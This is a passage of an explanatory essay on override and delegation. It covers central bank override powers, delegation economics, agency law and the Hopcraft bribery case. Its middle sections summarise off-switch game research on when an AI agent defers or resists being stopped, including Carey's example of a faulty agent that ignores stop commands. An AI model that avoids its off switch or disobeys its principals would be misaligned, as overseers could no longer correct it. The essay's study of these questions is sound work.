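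An independent review in 2023 recommended abolishing section 11, and the government's bill, as introduced that November, would have done so. The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* records that Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, told a committee in early 2024 that the power had never been used, that similar countries had nothing like it, and that the executive should not confront the bank directly. Parliament would still be able to override the bank by passing a law.

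In Lohmann's model, though, even an effective override power goes unused, because the bank gives way before the government has to act. A power would also go unused if using it would harm the government so much that the bank could ignore the threat. Telling the two cases apart would require a crisis in which the bank moved towards the government's wishes, and even then it would be hard to know whether it did so because of the threat.

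Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, wanted to keep the government's power to override it. He called the process "politically demanding" and expected governments to use it only in rare and extreme circumstances. He warned that without this power, a government in a crisis would rush through a new law. The economist Steven Hamilton recalled that in the 1930s the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to expand spending, but the head of what was then the central bank refused to lend the government money, and the government had no recourse. Roughly the same thing happens in the model when a slump arrives and the cost of overriding is too high.

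Richard Denniss of The Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that abolishing ministers' formal power to overrule the bank could make it less independent, contrary to the usual view. Without an open way to overrule the bank, ministers might pressure board members in private, where they risk little because voters don't see it.

A Treasury official's evidence to the committee was misleading because it listed New Zealand among the countries whose executives cannot override the central bank. Section 125 lets New Zealand's government override the bank's objective, though not its decisions.

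The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* kept the override power in section 11. It replaced only the section's opening subsection, with a new duty on the boards to keep the government informed. Since March 2025, the law has also barred anyone, including the government, from directing members of the new interest-rate board, but this is subject to the rest of the Act, so section 11 still prevails.

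The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* reported that the Greens had secured this outcome in return for their votes. Their Treasury spokesman, Nick McKim, was relieved that the Treasurer had kept "the power to cut interest rates". He was describing a tool for ordinary years, but in Lohmann's model the government must not use its override that way. If enough politicians shared his view, using the power would do a government less political damage, and people might begin to expect its use.

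### Giving up the last word to get more effort

A principal may also limit its power to override because the agent works harder when its decisions will stand. Aghion and Tirole explain why in their 1997 paper on formal and real authority. Suppose the pump firm's manager and a human buyer each look for a better way to source castings. The manager finds the best project for her with probability 0.5. It is worth 10 to her and 0.2 to the buyer. The buyer finds his own favourite with probability *e*, and the effort of searching reduces his payoff by *e*²/2. His favourite is worth 9 to her and 1 to him. If neither finds a project, neither gains anything.

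If the manager keeps the last word, the buyer's project goes ahead only when she has found nothing. He chooses *e* to maximise

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5*e* − *e*²/2,

which gives *e* = 0.5. She expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 7.25.

If she gives up the last word, the buyer carries out his own project whenever he finds it and accepts hers otherwise. He now maximises

*e* + (1 − *e*) × 0.5 × 0.2 − *e*²/2,

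which gives *e* = 0.9. She expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 8.6. She loses 1 whenever both have found something, but the buyer's extra effort is worth more to her than that.

She would do even better if she kept formal authority, the right to decide, but everyone knew she was too busy to look for projects. The buyer would then have real authority and would raise *e* to 1, and she would get 9.

A manager inside a firm, however, cannot easily give up the power to override decisions. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that bosses only lend authority to subordinates and can take it back. Courts generally will not enforce a manager's promise to let a buyer's decisions stand, so she needs her own reasons to keep the promise.

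In the example, delegation is worth 8.6 − 7.25 = 1.35 more to her per decision. When both have found a project, she could gain 1 by breaking her promise and imposing hers. Suppose that doing so once would destroy the buyer's trust for good, and that after each decision there is a probability δ of another. She keeps her promise if

1.35 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means if δ is at least 0.43. But suppose that one day the buyer's project would cost her 20, while hers would still earn 10. She could then gain 30 by overruling him, and would keep her promise only if δ were at least 0.96. Her promise therefore holds in ordinary disagreements and breaks in extreme ones. The lost trust does the work that the cost of an override does in Lohmann's model.

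### What changes when the agent is software

An AI agent has no career or pet project to lose when the manager overrules it, and will normally collect as many quotes after being overruled as it did before. If *e* stayed at 0.9 whoever made the final decision, the manager would get 9.05 by keeping the power to override and 8.6 by giving it up, so the argument from effort would favour keeping it.

The people who work alongside the software may still make less effort. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model a principal who gives authority to either an AI or a human agent. The human must make an effort to learn which options are good. The AI may make choices closer to the principal's own, but the human has less reason to make that effort if the AI will decide. When the principal needs the human's effort,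 she is more likely to give the human authority, and may invest less in making the AI reliable.

The pump firm's numbers show how that can happen. Let an AI agent with exactly the manager's preferences search in her place, finding the best project with probability *q*, and give it the last word over the buyer. He then searches with *e* = 1 − *q*, and she expects

10*q* + 9(1 − *q*)².

With no AI agent she gets 9. With one that succeeds half the time she gets 7.25, because the buyer has cut his effort in half. She does better with the agent only when *q* passes about 0.89. This result depends on the buyer's effort being valuable and hard to obtain in any other way. Overriding the AI agent could also weaken the effort of the staff who keep its supplier records up to date, since they have less reason to take care if the manager often ignores the agent's decisions.

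Suppliers also respond to the manager's power to override, whether the buyer is a person or a program. Suppose a foundry must spend $3,000 on a mould before casting, and expects the manager to cancel one order in ten after that. Unless it can recover the money, it will add about $330 to the price of every order. The manager's firm pays this even if the manager never cancels anything, just as the government in Kydland and Prescott's argument gets inflation that surprises no one.

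The firm could instead agree to pay the foundry $3,000 if the manager cancels only because she has changed her mind. The foundry would then no longer need the higher price. The manager could still cancel a disastrous order, but she would let the agent's decision stand when the mistake would cost the firm less than $3,000. The contract could waive the fee if the foundry had forged its certificate.

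## Why an agent would accept being overruled: the off-switch game

The pump firm's manager can refuse an order only if the agent shows it to her before signing, or leaves her some way to stop it. A program whose only goal is to get castings ordered has a reason to avoid doing either, because it fails to place any order she refuses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a program with no survival instinct has a reason to avoid its off switch if it cannot reach its goal while it is off.

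*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) is the standard model of this problem. In it, an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is. Unlike the agent that always wanted 200 extra castings, this one has no goal of its own to protect.

### Act, stop or ask

Suppose the agent is considering an action that is worth *U* to the manager, where *U* may be negative. The manager knows *U*, but the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the manager, who either allows it (*U*) or stops it (0). Strictly speaking, stopping the action is a veto, not an override.

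Let π(*U*) be the probability that she approves an action worth *U*. The value of deferring to her, compared with the agent's best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The first term is the agent's expected payoff if it asks, and the second is its expected payoff from acting or stopping on its own, whichever is higher.

If she approves every action with a positive value and refuses every action with a negative one, asking keeps all the good outcomes and removes all the bad ones, so Δ is never below zero. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's 2019 book. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user says yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so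 asking is worth 18.

The gain of 8 comes entirely from the assistant's uncertainty. If it were certain that the hotel was worth 10, asking the user could not help, and any chance that she would say no would lower the expected value. Her answer also has to depend on what the hotel is worth to her. If she refused at random, the assistant would do at least as well by ignoring her.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

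Real people sometimes stop good actions and approve bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch, because the car is nearly certain of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

To see where the line falls, suppose an order is worth 10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the manager gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in either case. Then

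deferring is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*),

acting is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).

When *p* is above one half, acting is better than stopping, and deferring is better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which is how often the agent would be wrong if it acted alone. The agent should therefore defer only to a reviewer who errs less often than it does. When *p* is below one half, the agent would otherwise do nothing, and deferring is better if *e* is less than *p*.

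| Reviewer's error rate *e* | Deferring when *p* = 0.6 | Deferring when *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.02 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Acting without asking | 2.0 | 9.0 |

A reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time still helps when *p* is 0.6, but one who is wrong only 10% of the time does harm when *p* is 0.95.

Review also takes time. If that time lowers the payoff by 1 per review, the manager's error threshold falls from 1 − *p* to 0.9 − *p*. At *p* = 0.6, the manager must now err less than 30% of the time instead of 40%. At *p* = 0.95, no reviewer is good enough, because even a perfect one adds only 0.5, less than the 1 lost to review. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original result depends on human feedback being free, and credits the point to Rachel Freedman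 and Adam Gleave.

The manager and the agent receive the same payoff in this game, so she can use the same comparison to decide what to review. Suppose half the orders have *p* = 0.6 and half have *p* = 0.95, she errs in 10% of reviews, and each review costs 1. The average payoff per order, after review costs, is 5.5 if she reviews nothing, 5.75 if she reviews everything, and 6.5 if the agent sends her only the orders with *p* = 0.6.

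That arrangement works only if the agent can tell which orders are doubtful. Suppose it puts *p* at 0.95 for orders that are good only 60% of the time. Her review would raise their value from 2 to 4 after costs, but the agent expects a review to make things worse, so it doesn't ask for one. Making the agent doubt everything isn't a solution either. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the system was most useful to its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more options.

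### Unequal stakes, shared mistakes and partial views

Comparing error rates is enough only if a good order gains as much as a bad one loses. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the two to differ, and also let the reviewer be better at spotting one kind of order than the other. (Their main theorem misprints one of the error rates, but the proof has the right formula.) Let a good order gain *G* and a bad one lose *L*, and suppose the reviewer refuses a share *r* of good orders and approves a share *a* of bad ones. Deferring then beats acting if

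(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*L* > *p* *r* *G*.

The left side is the losses she prevents and the right side is the gains she blocks.

Neth shows how reliable the user's answers may need to be. If the hotel's value is now equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, booking it would be a mistake 10% of the time, but a mistake loses only 5 on average, while a good booking gains 45. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

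Large losses have the opposite effect. Suppose an order gains 10 if it is good and loses 100 if it is bad, and the agent is right 95% of the time. Review is then worthwhile even if the manager errs in a third of cases. If the firm sent her only the orders she judges more accurately than the agent does, it would leave out some of the orders most worth checking.

The reviewer's error rate also has to be measured on the agent's own proposals. Suppose the manager errs on 5% of a random sample of orders, and 90% of the agent's proposals are good. If a good order gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, acting without review is worth 8 on average, and her review should raise that to 8.5. But if she relies on the same supplier records as the agent, whatever misled the agent will often mislead her. If she misses 80% of its bad proposals and still refuses 5% of its good ones, deferring to her is worth only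 7.75.

A reviewer can also be perfectly rational and still not know enough. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has code that suits either the old version or the new one. Only she knows the version, and only the agent knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

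| | Old-type code | New-type code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is 1. Suppose instead that the agent runs old-type code without asking and asks only about new-type code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is new-type, and she still refuses on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.75, so the agent does better by not always asking, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she makes no errors of reasoning.

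The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell the human which code it has. She could then approve only the two good combinations, for a payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the human more information, or letting the agent send her a slightly richer message, makes the agent defer less often. The expected payoff never falls in these cases, but the researchers argue that less deference can still be a problem because a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

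*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) builds on the same division of knowledge. Only the human knows her preferences, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is likely to be. The pump firm is in a similar position, since the manager knows how much a late delivery would matter and the agent knows which foundries are overbooked.

### An agent that is wrong about what people want

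If people make mistakes, an agent that understands them well can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), using a model in which a person gives a series of orders and a robot infers what she values from them. The best possible robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise it serves her better by acting on what it has inferred, and in time it follows only the orders that are right.

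The proof assumes that the robot's model of the human is accurate. When the researchers removed some of the things she cared about from the model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Suppose the pump firm's agent has learned from fifty orders that the manager wants low costs, and she then tells it to buy from the more expensive foundry. If its model omits her wish to keep two foundries in business, the instruction will look like a mistake. Adding irrelevant factors to the model did much less harm in the simulations and made the robot more obedient.

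Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that designers should aim in the long run for machines that judge when to obey, but "err on the side of obedience" for now.

A trial period cannot catch every fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a system that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same thing. Its predictions of what the person will order look perfect, and when the trial ends it takes the bad action every time. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.)

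Carey's main example is a programming error that reverses a sign in the agent's goal. The error is present 10% of the time, and the action is harmful half the time. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the agent causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The best possible outcome is a gain of 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. An off switch doesn't help if the agent may ignore it. The faulty agent expects a good result whatever the person's preferences are, so an order to stop gives it no reason to change its decision.

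If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey a stop command, the person can get an average gain of 0.9. But the problem returns if the agent can take another route where nobody can give the command. Carey therefore wants a small, separately verified module to carry out shutdown commands, and wants the agent to have a slight incentive to keep that module.

This is all consistent with the original theorem, which assumes that the agent's model is right, but it limits what a principal should expect from the theorem. People want an off switch mainly in case something in the agent goes wrong, and the faulty part may be the one that was supposed to make the agent defer. The pump firm would be wise to have its bank reject payments above $20,000, whatever the agent has concluded about the manager's wishes.

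### Whether deference can be guaranteed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by learning something for free. Neth objects that the theorem doesn't cover every agent. An agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it could be misleading. An agent that is unsure whether it will draw the right conclusion from the information may also turn it down.

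He also argues that deferring isn't the same as learning. In the second hotel example, suppose the user's answer is wrong 2% of the time. Booking at once is worth 40, and doing whatever she says is worth 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is also worth 40, because the assistant would book either way, so it has no reason to let her decide.

One reply is that an agent is right not to defer to a person who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this if the agent's initial beliefs about the person's preferences are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify a person's goals correctly, since the agent would let her correct it. If the agent's willingness to be corrected depends on its initial beliefs, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

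The 1.2% threshold is so low because it assumes that the user is as likely to misjudge a hotel she would love as one she would barely notice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person whose mistakes fall mostly on unimportant choices. Suppose she flips a coin whenever the hotel is worth between −5 and 5 and is otherwise always right. She errs 5% of the time, but asking her is still worth 40.4, more than booking at once, because her errors only involve hotels that make little difference to her.

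This makes deference more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The model also doesn't cover an agent that can learn about the person's preferences in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of other ways to learn as a third condition on the result, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

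The lack of a guarantee that an agent will ask first matters more when its action can't be undone. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If an agent were confident enough to carry out that plan without asking, a single mistake would be irreversible. A pump manufacturer, by contrast, can tolerate an agent that occasionally fails to ask about an $18,000 order.

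### Learning when to ask

The original game has a single round, so neither side can learn from experience. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to repeated rounds. In each round, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust it or check. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she checks.

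Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting alone more often, the human is not left worse off. The main condition is that whenever either side changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a single measure shared by both sides. A second condition concerns the burden of asking. Overman and Bayati regard these conditions as specifications for whoever decides how much asking, checking and unsafe actions lower the payoffs, and they don't claim that the conditions hold naturally.

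In their first test, an agent crossed a grid containing patches of lava. When the human stepped in, she picked a random move that avoided the lava, without knowing where the agent was going. The agent still learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to check there, and they finished the task without a safety violation. The second test used office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Training also reduced safety violations in these tasks, but a second language model played the human.

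A purchasing manager may be harder to train, especially if she has approved the last hundred requests and stopped reading them. Her firm can also have its software hold every order above a certain size until she approves it, whether or not the agent sees a reason to ask. The game deliberately leaves out this option.

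## How agency law binds a principal to an agent's acts

A spending limit built into the pump firm's payment software can stop an order before it goes out. A limit the firm has only told its buyer about is weaker, because a seller may never hear of it and deliver the goods in good faith. Agency law then determines whether the firm has to pay. Courts developed the rules of agency law for human agents, so this section first treats the buyer as an employee.

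### Where authority comes from

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of authority. The buyer has actual authority to make a deal if, when he makes it, he reasonably believes from what the firm has conveyed to him that the firm wants him to do so. A careless instruction can therefore commit the firm to something the manager never intended. If she writes "get that lathe, whatever it takes", he might reasonably conclude that she has lifted his usual limit.

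The buyer has apparent authority if the seller reasonably believes, because of something the firm said or did, that he has authority to act for it. The buyer cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. But if the firm calls him its head of purchasing and pays for his large orders year after year, sellers have good reason to believe he is authorized to place them.

Even if the seller thinks the buyer is acting for himself, the firm cannot avoid this by relying on a private limit on the buyer's authority that would have surprised a seller who knew about the firm.

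If the buyer had neither kind of authority, the firm can still adopt the deal by ratifying it. The law then treats the deal as if the buyer had actual authority from the start.

### A $60,000 lathe on a $50,000 limit

Suppose the manager tells the buyer to spend no more than $50,000 on a used lathe, and the buyer agrees to pay $60,000. The buyer knows the limit, so he has no actual authority to agree to that price.

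If the seller knows the limit too, it cannot reasonably believe the buyer may agree to $60,000, and the deal doesn't bind the firm. The firm doesn't owe $50,000 either, because nobody agreed to sell the lathe at that price. The seller generally has no claim against the buyer for pretending to have authority, since it knew he lacked it.

If the seller reasonably doesn't know the limit, perhaps because the firm has paid for several of the buyer's $70,000 orders, the buyer has apparent authority and the firm owes the full $60,000. The firm can then claim its loss from the buyer, who had a duty to stay within his actual authority. That loss may be less than the $10,000 overspend. For example, if the firm resells the lathe for $57,000, it has lost $3,000.

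Now suppose the seller knew the limit, but the manager sees the invoice, keeps the lathe and uses it. She has very probably ratified the deal, and the firm owes $60,000. DeMott notes in *Ratification* that such a firm may argue that there was nothing to ratify, especially if the seller made the offer and the agent merely accepted it.

| What happened | Does the firm owe $60,000? | Can it recover from the buyer? |
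|---|---|---|
| Seller knew the limit and the firm refuses the lathe | No | Only if the episode cost it something |
| Seller reasonably did not know the limit | Yes | Yes, for its loss |
| Firm learned of the deal and kept the lathe | Yes | Usually not in the US, unless it kept the lathe to avoid a loss |

The last row can surprise a principal, because under American law ratification usually also releases the agent from liability to the principal. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, gives an example of the exception. An agent lends the principal's money without authority, the borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy. Filing the claim doesn't release the agent, because the principal is only trying to limit her loss. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify a deal while expressly keeping her claims against the agent.

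### What the manager has to know, and what her silence means

A principal can ratify only what she knows about. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If the manager keeps the lathe because she thinks it cost $48,000, she hasn't agreed to pay $60,000 for it.

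DeMott describes a 2008 Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled his client's car accident claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court would not accept this without further investigation, because nothing the client had signed indicated that accepting the fund's money would approve the settlement.

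Silence alone usually does not ratify a deal, even if the principal knows everything about it. It can count as assent if her past dealings with the seller make her failure to object look like agreement. Keeping the benefit of the deal also counts toward ratification. South African law protects her most strongly, because a court there will find ratification only if no other interpretation of her conduct is reasonable.

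The manager must also accept the whole deal or none of it. She cannot keep the lathe and drop the maintenance contract that came with it, because the seller never agreed to sell the lathe alone. If she accepts a deal that the buyer secured with a false statement, the firm becomes responsible for that statement too. As a limited exception, Dutch law may require the seller to accept part of the deal to reduce its losses.

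DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option. Suppose the buyer had no apparent authority and the manager waits a month before deciding. She accepts the deal if similar lathes now sell for $70,000 and refuses it if they sell for $45,000. Meanwhile, the seller may have turned away other customers.

Legal systems limit this advantage in different ways. In the United States, the seller can withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies. In England the seller can't, because the ratification takes effect from the day of the original deal. In Germany, the seller can demand an answer, and if the principal says nothing for two weeks, the law treats her silence as a refusal. An early version of a proposed European contract code treated silence as acceptance, but a later version reversed this.

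### Revocation and its exceptions

The firm can revoke the buyer's actual authority at any time, even if it promised not to, though it may then owe him damages for breaking the promise. The revocation takes effect when he has notice of it. It cannot undo Monday's order, because whether that order binds the firm depends on the authority he had when he placed it.

Revocation does not automatically end the buyer's apparent authority, which lasts until the seller can no longer reasonably believe he still acts for the firm. If the manager dismisses him on Tuesday and tells nobody else, an order he signs with a regular supplier on Thursday may still bind the firm, so she has to tell the suppliers as well as the buyer that his authority has ended.

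The power to revoke has two narrow exceptions. The first is a power given as security. For example, a bank lends the firm money on condition that the bank may sell the firm's lathe if the firm doesn't repay. That power protects the bank, so the firm cannot withdraw it while the debt remains, unless they have agreed otherwise. The second is an irrevocable proxy, which lets someone else vote a shareholder's shares and must comply with the relevant legislation.

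Authority can also lapse without anyone revoking it. If the pump factory burns down, a buyer who hears about it should realise that the firm no longer wants a lathe, and his actual authority ends. An AI agent with no information about the fire would go on collecting quotes.

### When the agent is disloyal

A buyer who stays within his spending limit still owes the firm a duty of loyalty, and a breach of that duty can give the firm a reason to undo the deal. Under the *Restatement*, he may not take a benefit from a seller for himself or secretly sell the firm his own lathe. The firm can consent to either, but only if he tells it all the material facts and deals fairly. Its consent must cover a particular transaction or a type of transaction that it could expect in the ordinary course of his work, so a clause that let him profit from anything he bought would be too broad.

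If a firm's buyer and a seller agree to inflate the price and split the difference, the seller can't rely on apparent authority, because it knows the firm wouldn't want the buyer to make that deal.

English law gives a principal particularly strong remedies when its agent is bribed, as the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025) explains. If the seller secretly pays the buyer $2,000 to choose its lathe, the firm can recover $2,000 from the seller without proving that it overpaid for the lathe. It can instead claim the money from the buyer, because the law treats a bribe as the principal's property from the moment the agent receives it. If the buyer has spent the money on a motorcycle, the firm may be able to claim the motorcycle.

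The firm can also cancel the purchase, without a court's permission if it can return what it received. If it can't, a court can order cancellation on more flexible terms. If it is too late for either kind of cancellation, the firm can still end the contract going forward. It cannot use these remedies to recover the same money twice.

The firm could cancel even if the lathe was the best one available at a fair price. The court kept the rule strict to deter bribes. If principals had to prove how a bribe had affected the price, many would find a claim too difficult and expensive to bring.

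### Hopcraft: the broker who was never an agent

The *Hopcraft* judgment of 1 August 2025 decided three appeals about commissions that lenders paid to car dealers for introducing customers. The customers bought used cars on hire purchase, in which the lender buys the car from the dealer and the customer pays the lender in instalments. The dealer picked a lender from its panel and presented the lender's offer to the customer.

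| Customer and car | Amount borrowed | Commission | Share of amount borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopcraft, Fiat 500 | £8,280 | £183.26 | 2.2% |
| Wrench, Audi TT | £5,995 | £179.85 | 3.0% |
| Wrench, BMW 3 series | £8,750 | £408.98 | 4.7% |
| Johnson, Suzuki Swift | £6,399 | £1,650.95 | 25.8% |

Nobody told Amy Hopcraft about the commission. The other two customers' paperwork disclosed only that the lender or dealer might pay or receive one, without giving an amount. On the BMW loan, the dealer could choose an interest rate between 3.25% and 8.25%, and earned a larger commission if it chose a higher rate. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority banned that kind of commission in car finance from 2021.

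The customers argued that the commissions were bribes or secret profits, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. The Supreme Court reversed those findings. It refused the lenders' request to abolish the civil claim for bribery, but held that the claim requires the person who took the money to be a fiduciary, meaning someone who has undertaken to act with single-minded loyalty to another. The dealers had not undertaken to do so.

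The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) sets out the reasons. Each dealer was obviously trying to sell a car at a profit, and arranging credit was part of the sale. The dealers also had no authority to sign anything on the customers' behalf. Wrench gave evidence that the salesmen had promised to find him the best rate, but the court held that offering to find the best deal is different from offering to put one's own interests aside. The lenders had similarly argued that a wine waiter can recommend a bottle from his restaurant's stock without owing the diner a duty of loyalty.

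The court, however, rejected the lenders' argument that telling a customer a commission might be payable was enough to defeat a bribery claim. It held that a fiduciary must disclose all the material facts and get fully informed consent, so the vague clauses in Wrench's and Johnson's paperwork would not have protected a real fiduciary.

Johnson won anyway, under a section of the *Consumer Credit Act 1974* that lets courts reopen unfair credit relationships. The commission the lender paid the dealer was 55% of the total Johnson was charged for credit. The dealer's document described a panel of lenders and a recommendation suited to his needs, but the dealer had agreed to offer all its business to one lender first. Johnson hadn't read the document, but the court doubted that a lender could expect an inexperienced customer to read and understand it. The court ordered the lender to pay him the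 amount of the commission with interest.

This second route is uncertain for customers because it depends on the details of each case. An undisclosed commission doesn't make a relationship unfair on its own, and a commission as small as Hopcraft's would support a much weaker argument than Johnson's. Under the judgment, a broker could still be a fiduciary if it undertakes to act only for its client. In October 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority proposed a compensation scheme for car-finance agreements made between 2007 and 2024, according to RPC's *The boundaries of bribery*.

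### How much of this carries over to AI agents

If the pump firm replaces its buyer with an AI agent, it no longer has a buyer who owes it these duties. Software is not a legal agent, so it owes the firm no loyalty, and the firm cannot sue it for the extra $10,000.

The rules for binding the firm might be easier to adapt. Apparent authority depends on what the seller reasonably believed and what the firm did to cause that belief, so a court could apply much the same test to a firm that tells its suppliers to accept orders from its software. Actual authority is harder to adapt because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed, but a court could instead ask how a reasonable person would have understood the firm's instructions to the software.

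Ratification is also hard to apply to software. The American Law Institute reports a case about a marketing company that had sent unauthorised advertising by text message. The court held that five other companies could not have ratified the messages, because the sender had not been acting as their agent. Taken literally, that reasoning would also prevent a firm from ratifying a program's act. A court would probably still make a firm pay for a lathe that its software had ordered and the firm knowingly kept, perhaps by treating the order as the firm's own. Lack of knowledge could be a more practical difficulty, since a manager whose software places 200 orders a month may not know the terms of most of them.

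Loyalty is harder still because several parties shape what an AI agent does. A developer trains the model, another company may build it into a shopping service, and the user gives it a task. The *Restatement* lets an agent serve several principals in one transaction, but the agent must deal in good faith with each and tell each about the others. A program cannot owe those duties, and the user may not know what instructions the other companies gave it.

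A user who suspects a hidden commission would therefore have to seek a remedy from the company that received it. Under *Hopcraft*, an English court might treat an online shop whose assistant recommends the shop's own products much like the car dealers. A service that charges users a fee, sells nothing itself and can sign contracts in their name looks more like a true agent. Even then, advertising "the best deal" would probably not be enough to show that the company had undertaken a duty of loyalty.

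### Whether to apply agency law at all

Legal scholars disagree about how to apply agency law to AI agents. Kolt uses it, together with economics, to identify what can go wrong. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Agency law has long dealt with such gaps in a principal's instructions. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of rewards, monitoring and lawsuits will work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret. He wants new technical and legal arrangements that make AI agents' activities visible and settle who is liable for harm.

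Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic about controlling the software and more sceptical of applying the law to it directly. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them. Programs deal with online shops and banks through interfaces that accept only certain requests, so an interface can enforce a limit that a human agent might ignore. They also argue, against Kolt, that people may be able to monitor software better than one another.

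Their argument is strongest for numerical limits. If the payment system rejects anything above $50,000, the firm has much less need of a legal claim for the excess. A hidden commission is different, because an order that favours the wrong seller can still be valid and within budget. Desai and Riedl recognise that computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent of the duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they propose that developers include these duties when aligning AI systems. They also want AI agents to explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes. But a provider that earns commissions has a reason not to train its software to be loyal, and better training methods don't remove that reason.

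Another objection is that the word "agent" is misleading. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has called for society to take the word's legal and social sense seriously. Desai and Riedl reply that AI agents are fundamentally software. They worry that describing this software as a representative, as the law describes a human agent, helps people who want to claim that software has become conscious or will soon match human intelligence.

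The word "agent" can also mislead users in a more ordinary way. Someone who signs up for a "personal shopping agent" may assume that it must put her interests first, but the software has no legal duty to her, and the company behind it may have promised very little. If that company did owe her a duty of loyalty, *Hopcraft* indicates that a line in its terms that it "may receive commissions" would not be enough for her informed consent. The company would have to tell her the material facts, which could include who was paying it and how much.

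## Contracts made by software: Quoine v B2C2 and Air Canada's chatbot

Much of agency law depends on what people knew and believed when they made a deal. When two programs make a deal, people may not learn of it until hours later. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that an absurd price did not entitle a cryptocurrency exchange to cancel such deals.

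### A password change and a price 250 times too high

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, meaning it kept offering to buy and sell so that other users would have someone to trade with. A program set Quoine's offers using the latest prices from other exchanges.

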